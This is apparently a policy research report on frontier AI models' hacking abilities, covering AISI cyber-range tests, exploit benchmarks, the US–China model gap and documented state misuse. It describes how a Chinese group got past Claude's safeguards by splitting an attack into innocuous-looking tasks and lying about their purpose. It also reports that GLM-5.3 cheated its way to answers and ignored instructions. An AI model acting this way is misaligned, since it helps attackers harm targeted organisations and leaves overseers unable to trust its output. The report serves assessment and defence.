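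The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through to reach the equipment, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial controls. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of the model, which AISI tested in May, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

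OpenAI had almost caught up on the exercises by the end of April. On the hardest set, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview scored 68.6 percent, according to AISI figures reported by Digital Today. This gap is smaller than the one between AISI's two published figures for Mythos Preview, 73 and 68.6 percent, so it is weak evidence of which model is better. GPT-5.5 also became the second model to complete one of the ranges. AISI concluded that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That is what one would expect if the ability comes from general progress in coding.

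### Writing exploits for a browser

A test of exploit writing separated the two models more clearly. Lee and Brumley (2026) objected in *ExploitBench* that earlier tests counted a crash as a success. A crash is only an early stage of an attack, and an intelligence service usually needs control of the machine. Their test uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. V8 is a hard target, and Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any one of these flaws, even though they are already public.

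For each flaw the model receives a short description, the vulnerable code and the patch that fixed it. It doesn't have to discover anything, so this is a test of n-day exploitation. The model has 300 turns, each consisting of some reasoning and one use of a tool. An automatic grader then checks for 16 achievements that become steadily more serious:

- Reaching the faulty code and making it misbehave or crash
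- Reading and changing memory inside the sandbox, an enclosure meant to contain any damage
- Reading and changing memory outside the sandbox
- Taking control of the program and running code of the attacker's choice

The grader uses random secret values, so a model cannot pass by printing the answer it thinks the grader wants.

Mosk gives ExploitBench scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, which was then Anthropic's most capable public model. He takes them from OpenAI and from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. The score is the share of the achievements that a model reaches, and it makes the models look closer than they are because even a weak model collects the easy ones. In Lee and Brumley's own runs, Mythos Preview ran its own code, which an attacker must do to control the browser, on 18 of the 41 flaws.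 Of the eight public models they tested, only GPT-5.5 did so, on one flaw, and only when it ran inside OpenAI's software.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen such tests into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a wide uncertainty range of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend. According to Epoch AI, some people saw no difference between the two models because several early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models already scored close to the maximum.

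### Finding flaws that nobody knows about

Discovery is harder to score because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program. Epoch AI therefore looked at the vulnerabilities that companies reported after some of them got access to Mythos Preview. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw.

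The increase may be due as much to spending as to the model. Anthropic offered the companies up to $100 million in free use, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for an equally long search. The security start-up AISLE says even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised. But recognising a known flaw is easier than searching a whole program for an unknown one, so this only partly supports the sceptics.

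Their better example is curl, a free program for transferring data. It is one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world, and its maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding issues than earlier tools. Most software has been checked far less than curl, so the model would probably find more elsewhere. But the result does suggest that AI tools were already good at finding flaws before Mythos.

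Mosk compared the companies in Anthropic's programme with Chinese technology firms, which could not use the model. The companies with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, and vendors took no longer to fix the flaws. His comparison rules out some other explanations, such as a rise in disclosures across the whole industry, but it cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the free computing that came with it. Epoch AI's conclusion seems right on this evidence. Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits. In discovery, its advantage was more that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, which still matters a great deal to anyone who has to check thousands of reports.

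### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI also said it was disclosing zero-days connected with the model to the maintainers of the affected software.

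Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5 percent. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, Astra scored 39.0 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, or Astra may have learned from published explanations of the older ones during training. In either case, the 39 percent is the better guide to what an attacker could do with a patch released last week. Astra's 100 percent is also not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 57.2 percent, because Lee and Brumley found that the software around a model can change how far it gets.

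The testing company Irregular tried GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 percent at each of those levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty ratings, presumably based on human experience, are an imperfect guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

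### A network with no planted way in

The Last Ones had become too easy, so AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no attack path planned by its designers, so a model has to find one itself, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains.

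The model starts on a computer that can reach the network, but it has no passwords for that network. Its goal is to obtain the scrambled password of the main administrator in the research division, which would give it control of that division's Windows machines. Volt Typhoon's operators sought the same kind of credential. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, also never succeeded, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

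The attacks were cheap, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The models had to do some original research, which included designing experiments, combining what they had learned from different machines, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

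AISI listed several reasons for caution, some of them substantial. It had switched off the safeguards that make the models refuse such work for ordinary customers. A mistake in the router's settings let a model pose as a machine inside the network, so it could skip breaking into the outer computers first. Real networks contain mistakes like this too, but the range was supposed to test that stage. A Windows feature that protects login details was off because it did not work well in the simulation, even though the test was about stealing a password. The network was also smaller and tidier than a real company's and had no cloud services. On the other hand, AISI thought a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

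### From ranges to real targets

The Last Ones had no defensive software, and Zero Energy had only automatic protection. Neither had people who could investigate an alarm and shut the intruder out. On The Last Ones, a model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so one that succeeded after fifty clumsy attempts would get the same result as one that got in without setting any off. In a real network, the clumsy attempts might end the operation and expose the exploit.

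How much a model's unreliability matters depends on who is attacking. For American agencies, which prefer stealth, a model that completes an attack in 3 of 10 attempts has a serious weakness, because each of the seven failures might alert the target. A service that cares less about being caught, as Chinese services are said to, could try again on another target.

Breaking in is also only part of an operation. Attackers have to choose a target, decide which of its secrets are worth taking, and sometimes keep access for years, as Volt Typhoon did. The Zero Energy test ends when the model obtains one password. A model that succeeds has done a difficult part of the operation, but the test provides no evidence about how it would perform in the months after a break-in.

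Many real targets, however, are easier than Zero Energy. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside their test environments during security evaluations. Most of them got in by simple means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Success on cyber ranges is therefore fairly strong evidence that models can attack poorly defended organisations.

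In June 2026 an American official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems within hours when American intelligence agencies ran it against their own networks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, stresses that the official did not say the model had exploited the flaws, and that nobody has claimed a real system was compromised. The public account depends on this one unnamed official. Outsiders cannot tell whether a foreign attacker could have done the same, because they do not know which systems the agencies tested, how serious the flaws were or how much access they gave the model. Classified networks are usually cut off from the internet, so an attacker would first have to reach them, as Stuxnet's makers had to reach Natanz.

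Publicly recorded attacks do not yet show the models' full abilities. In early November the NCSC's head said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, but none of them exploited a new kind of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These observations fit the view that attackers so far use AI mainly to do familiar things faster. They are less informative about intelligence services, which would save a new zero-day for a valuable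 target and try to use it unnoticed.

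## How close are adversary states to having comparable models?

China's best open-weight models are about four to seven months behind the best American models at attacking computer networks. There is little public evidence that Russia, Iran or North Korea has built anything comparable, but all three can download the Chinese models.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

The strongest evidence comes from a British government test published on December 8, 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* compares an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model whose weights Anthropic keeps private. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. Mythos 5 dates from June, and AISI takes it to represent the best closed models of that month, though Anthropic has since built better ones.

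*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI tested both models with the same software and standard set of hacking tools, and without internet access. AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 and ran Kimi as Moonshot supplies it. The first range, Doing Life, simulates a small company that follows basic security advice. Every machine has antivirus software, and the network rejects weaker login methods. The model starts inside the network and must complete a 23-step attack. Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and reached step 20 on average, while Mythos 5 completed it in 2 of 10 and reached step 19 on average.

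In a harder version, the model starts outside with no passwords and has to get in through a deliberately vulnerable website. Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never did, though its best attempt reached step 21. Kimi and Mythos 5 also made 12 attempts each at Zero Energy, the range that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten every time, and neither broke in.

Kimi's one extra success in ten attempts is no reason to think it is the better model. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could plausibly have a true success rate between 7 and 65 percent, and for 2 of 10 the range is 3 to 56 percent. The average number of steps is more informative because it also uses the failed attempts, and the two models' averages were almost the same. AISI's description of the models as "comparable" seems right, though it cautions that so few attempts could hide a modest difference.

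Martin reports that each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. AISI gave no equivalent figure for Mythos 5. An attacker also has to pay for failed attempts. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, a break-in on the first range would cost about $140 on average, which is still trivial for an intelligence service.

Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to trick or modify it. This is surprising because Moonshot said at launch that it had reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The reduction may have affected skills that AISI did not test, but Kimi could still match Mythos 5 on the ranges.

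Like AISI's earlier ranges, these had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that both models could autonomously attack small networks with basic protection, but that neither could break into a well-secured network with no known weaknesses.

AISI also did not test exploit writing, which matters more than network attacks to a service that wants its own zero-days. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was very weak at it. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model failed to get its own code running in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable models managed it in 20 on average. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American testing body.) Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, the 32-step range, where it averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models, according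 to TechInformed. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since closed much of the gap in network attacks, but whether it has done so in exploit writing is unknown.

### How AISI measures the gap

AISI published its first estimate of the gap in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches an open-weight model with an older closed model that had similar results, then counts the months between their release dates. The main open-weight model in the study was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) released in June.

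On 70 short tests of particular hacking skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The estimate of four to seven months therefore reflects results from two kinds of test, not a margin of error. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few ranges. A model may also stall on a range because it loses track of a long task, which has little to do with hacking.

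CAISI independently matched GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to Claude Opus 4.6, which also gives a gap of four months, though it found a gap of about six months in general abilities. The cyber gap has narrowed. AISI's internal tests put it at six to ten months through most of 2025. But these figures describe only the best open-weight model at the time. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, did worse on The Last Ones than an American model that was seven months older and had never been the leading model.

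In July AISI warned that the estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro has now done so for network attacks. It came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, but Epoch AI notes that Mythos 5 was only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber tests. From the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, the gap is about six and a half months, close to the top of AISI's range.

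Nobody can yet calculate the gap for the newest American abilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro could not match GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

The estimate also compares only released models. An intelligence service may get a domestic company's model before the public does, and American agencies were already running Mythos against their own networks in June. The gap between the NSA and China's Ministry of State Security could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between released models.

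### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai considered the model dangerous enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while it worked on safeguards, and gave selected security companies access first.

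Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Fable 5, a model Anthropic sells to the public. Z.ai also reported that the model found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some were about 40 years old. The model did worse than its Western competitors on other security tests.

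*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes OpenVuln, a service that Z.ai launched alongside the model to scan people's code for flaws. The service gives Z.ai, a Chinese company, a large collection of flaws in other people's software. China's 2021 reporting rule encourages Z.ai to report those flaws to the state, but probably does not require it.

On September 29 Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, an article about Anthropic's warning, reports that GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the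 time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and restricts access to its own best hacking model, so it benefits if customers and governments see open release as dangerous. But organisations without that interest also found GLM-5.3 highly capable. CAISI had called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model two weeks earlier. The testing company Irregular found that it could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models. Japan's AI Safety Institute measured its ability to write exploits at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

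In separate tests, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions and reached some correct answers by cheating (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). This is a weakness in an operation, where an intelligence service needs the model to follow instructions such as avoiding detection or leaving certain machines alone.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. He thought this weakened the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks is reasonable evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence about whether states have used the model in attacks. A state that runs the model on its own computers leaves no record with Z.ai, and a victim usually cannot tell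 which model wrote an exploit.

### 360's system

In June 2026 Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360 (formerly Qihoo 360), presented Tulongfeng, a tool that searches for vulnerabilities automatically, and called it "China's version of Mythos". The company said it had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105. Reuters could not verify either number, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

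The confirmed flaws are about 3 percent of the total. The rest may include many false alarms, or the authorities may not have checked them yet. A count of flaws is a poor measure of ability without their severity and the amount of software searched. 360 also has an obvious commercial interest.

The claim for Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best supported of the three, because a government institute with no commercial interest tested it and an American model under the same conditions. The claim for GLM-5.3 comes second. Several independent testers agree that it is a strong model, but the closest comparison with Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic. 360's claim has much less support than the other two.

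Zhou conceded that Chinese models were still 20 to 30 percent behind in basic ability, but said China could not wait for them to catch up. He said 360 had therefore built its tool by combining models with its own expertise, databases of known vulnerabilities and automated tools. He compared the American approach to training a genius hacker and his own to organising a professional team.

Better software around a model could plausibly make up for a weaker model. The American start-up AISLE said in June that its system was already beating Mythos on several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). That is also a company's claim about its own product, but Lee and Brumley's browser test showed that the software around a model can determine whether it succeeds. The country with the best model may therefore not have the best hacking system. AISI gave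 both models the same software, so its comparison measured only the models. Moonshot or a Chinese intelligence service could probably get more out of Kimi with software designed for it.

The United States can do the same, however. A good system helps a weaker model catch up only while the stronger model's owner lacks an equally good one. If both sides build one, the side with the better model should regain the advantage.

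### Domestic research

Chinese companies may be catching up mainly through their own work. After a long first stage of training produces a *base model*, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens behaviour that succeeds. Hacking suits this method because a computer can check whether an exploit worked.

Both of the strongest Chinese models came from this second stage. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more computing used for further training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of tasks. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all of the improvement to more reinforcement learning and artificial practice environments, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The two GLM versions came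 out only about two months apart.

If these accounts are accurate, a Chinese company can make a model much better at hacking in a few months without building a new base model. That would help explain why the gap has narrowed. But the companies have a reason to emphasise their own research, and neither account rules out that the companies used American models to prepare some of the training material.

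### Distillation

American officials put more emphasis on distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers. The company needs one or many ordinary accounts with the stronger model's developer, but not access to the model's weights. The method is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

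On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder.

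According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), in talks in July Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. In the same article, an unnamed American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

In July, Kimi K3 did well on general tests but could not write working exploits, which suggests a limit to what distillation can transfer. One explanation, from The Decoder, is that Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a company that collected Claude's answers would get plenty of good programming examples but very few good attacks.

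Distillation could still help indirectly. A company could copy general programming skill, which tends to bring hacking skill with it, and then add its own training in hacking. In that case both Reuters' American official and the people close to Chinese developers would be partly right, and outsiders could not easily tell how much of the model's hacking skill came from each source.

The White House argued in an April 23 memorandum that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as an example. AISI's December result also counts against the memorandum if Kimi K3.1 Pro owes much to distillation, because the model matched Mythos 5 on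 ranges that AISI had only just built and that Moonshot could not have prepared for.

The result also suggests that distillation is not the whole explanation. Anthropic tightly restricts access to Mythos 5, so Moonshot would have had difficulty collecting many of the model's answers. Copying Fable might explain part of the result, but the rest probably came from Moonshot's own training. If Chinese developers' own research now produces most of their gains, stopping distillation would slow them much less.

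### Theft and unauthorised access

Stealing a model's weights would give an adversary far more than distillation would. The thief would have the complete model, and could strip out its safeguards and run it without the developer's knowledge. The weights are ordinary files, but they are very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, and these would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A hacker would have to get into the developer's best-protected servers and copy out a similar amount of data unnoticed. An employee might find it easier to steal from the inside, as Peter Williams did when he took exploit components from L3Harris.

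Stolen weights also go out of date. If open-weight models catch up within four to seven months, a thief gains at most that much time over someone who waits. A few months can still be valuable to an intelligence service that wants to find flaws before American companies repair them.

An adversary could also steal the vulnerabilities a model has found. Fasano and colleagues report that companies with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A spy who could read a company's list of unpatched vulnerabilities would not need the model to find them. Stealing such a list may be easier than stealing model weights, because many companies keep these lists and some protect them badly.

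An adversary's simplest method is to use an American model through a stolen account or one opened under a false name. In 2025 Anthropic said that hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, but that does not stop someone with a convincing false identity. The developer can still block customers and see what they ask, so an intelligence service that uses this method reveals its targets to an American company. A patient state may therefore do better with a slightly weaker model on its own computers.

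### Computing power

Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Reuters reported in June that the controls had kept Chinese models from catching up, although the gap had narrowed over the past year. Pukar Hamal, who runs the American company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacked both the chips and the data for a competitive frontier model. For hacking, that view is hard to reconcile with AISI's December result, unless "competitive" means level with the newest American models. Chinese companies may also be getting around the controls, since Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are restricted.

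Chips matter less for running a model than for training it. The best AI chips each hold a few hundred gigabytes, so one copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro would need around ten of them if each parameter takes one byte. GLM-5.3, with 700 billion parameters, is a quarter of the size. A government agency could afford to run either. At AISI's prices, a hundred successful break-ins on the first range would cost about $14,000, including the cost of failed attempts.

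A shortage of chips would limit a broad search for new vulnerabilities more, because such a search needs many copies of a model running at once. Chinese companies have to divide a smaller supply of chips among training new models, serving customers and any work for the state. So American agencies and companies can probably search more software in the same time, even when the models are equally good.

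Cheaper models make up for some of this. In AISI's July tests, a long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the companies' advertised prices. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. The extra attempts help if the weaker model occasionally succeeds, but they only trigger more alarms if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

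### Russia, Iran and North Korea

The published comparisons are between American and Chinese models and contain almost nothing about Russia, Iran or North Korea. One of these three countries could have a secret military model, but building it would have required many advanced chips, which all three have trouble buying.

Open release has made this question less important. Since November, any adversary state's intelligence service has been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches one of America's most restricted models from June at attacking small networks. Moonshot, its developer, cannot withdraw it. The model did not refuse AISI's tasks, so the services do not have to overcome any safeguards. They will probably get each later improvement at about the same time as everyone else, some months after the American companies first have it.

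An intelligence service still needs people who can set the model up, choose targets and judge whether its reports are true. Russia's GRU has experienced operators who could do this. North Korea could pay for the equipment with stolen cryptocurrency, if a supplier would sell it or a data centre abroad would rent it out. Iranian-affiliated hackers already attack industrial controllers, and many of the organisations that use these controllers have weaker defences than AISI's cyber ranges.

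These countries may gain more from open-weight models than China does. China has thousands of vulnerability researchers and companies that can build systems around a model. An intelligence service with only a few skilled people can get an assistant that can attempt a 23-step attack on its own, paying only for computing. But the service still depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models. Moonshot's attempt to reduce Kimi's hacking ability and Z.ai's two-week delay suggest these companies have begun to hesitate.

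## How do states already use AI in cyber operations?

State-backed hackers use AI to study targets, write deceptive emails, build malicious software, break into networks and sort what they steal. The best-documented cases involve Chinese and Russian groups that used American models, because the companies running those models caught them and published what they found. American use is harder to establish, because nearly everything the public knows about the NSA's work with Claude Mythos comes from anonymous sources.

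### The NSA and Claude Mythos

Axios reported in April 2026 that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Engineers Deploy Inside NSA to Run Mythos Cyber AI*. In early June, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement told the newspaper that Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*).

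Other outlets drew different conclusions from the same story. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* describes the NSA as already using the model in offensive operations, while Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) treats that as unconfirmed. It was also unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only adapted and set up the model. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the arrangement, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026).

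The reported details (six engineers and a model that "would be useful" against China or Iran) are good evidence that the NSA was preparing to use Mythos offensively, but they don't establish that it had broken into anything.

Parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 later that month, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). But the agency continued its experiments. On August 16 The New York Times reported that the NSA had permission to use several versions of Mythos experimentally. According to a summary of the story published two days later by a Russian security news site (Antipov, 2026, *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*), the NSA was using the model to test American military networks and to look for potential weak points in the infrastructure of China, Russia, North Korea and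 Iran.

That is the most specific public report of American work against foreign networks, but it leaves much unclear, including how the agency looked for weak points. It could study a copy of a router's software in its own laboratory, or probe the router while a foreign company is using it. Antipov's headline describes the NSA testing Mythos "on the networks" of the four countries, which goes further than his text.

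Some of the people who talk to reporters about Mythos have a stake in the matter. The Pentagon was trying to remove Anthropic's products from military systems that summer, and a former senior official said that giving up Mythos would amount to "unilateral disarmament". Stories about how much the NSA needs the model help Anthropic and the people who want the government to keep using it. Still, two newspapers, two months apart, reported offensive work, and an American official separately said that intelligence agencies were running Mythos against their own networks. There is therefore good evidence that the NSA uses the model, but a successful break-in remains speculation.

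### A Chinese group's use of Claude

The first detailed account of a state-backed group using AI to carry out an attack was Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group that it calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. In the ten days after detecting the group, it banned the group's accounts and notified affected organisations.

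A member of the group chose each target. Software the group had written then split the attack into small jobs that each looked harmless by itself, and gave them to several copies of Claude. The hackers also lied to Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People approved the main decisions, such as when to start attacking and which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

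Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the timing and volume of the requests. At their peak, requests arrived several times a second, faster than a person can type, so a program must have been sending them. The requests are weaker evidence for an exact percentage, because Anthropic could see what the group asked Claude but not how long its members spent planning, writing their own software or working with other tools.

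The model also sometimes made the hackers' work harder. Its output included passwords that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries, so people had to check its results. The group relied mostly on free security-testing tools. Its advantage was the ability to attack many organisations at once with little labour, but most of the attacks apparently failed.

In publishing the case, Anthropic had to admit that hackers had got past its safeguards, but it also advertised Claude's capabilities and argued that defenders need such models. The report contains no evidence for the link to the Chinese state, and no technical traces that other investigators could look for in their own records. Anthropic later used the weaker phrase "suspected state-sponsored". Its evidence that someone used Claude this way is strong, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's word about who it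 was.

### Russian operations

Early Russian uses of language models were less impressive. The group APT28, which Western governments link to the GRU, built prompts for a language model into LAMEHUG, a malicious program that collects information from a victim's computer. According to CSIS, the security company CrowdStrike found that this did not make LAMEHUG meaningfully more effective or sophisticated. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes two other malicious programs that suspected Russian hackers aimed at Ukrainian organisations. The hackers had apparently used a language model to disguise both programs' purpose by padding them with harmless code, including 32 separate checks for daylight saving time in one of them.

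Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. The company calls the group GTG-20006 and says its identification is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

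The group used AI at every stage. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, changed it until it went undetected. Defenders normally gain time when they learn to recognise a malicious program, because its makers have to write another. Anthropic concludes that, "at least in theory", a capable attacker could now rebuild its tools faster than defenders can learn to detect them. It published no figures for how quickly the agents rebuilt the malware or how often they succeeded.

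In July, Microsoft had published its own report on how the hackers reached hotel guests' devices, which makes the operation itself more credible. But the account of what AI contributed still comes from Anthropic. WDBO reported that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it had a commercial reason to look vigilant.

In November 2026 Google described what it considered the first fully automated AI cyberattack and attributed it to Russian-speaking hackers (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). This case is not a documented use by a state, because the hackers' language is not evidence that the Russian government was involved. Their tools worked quickly but left obvious traces, which would make them unattractive to an intelligence service that wants to stay hidden.

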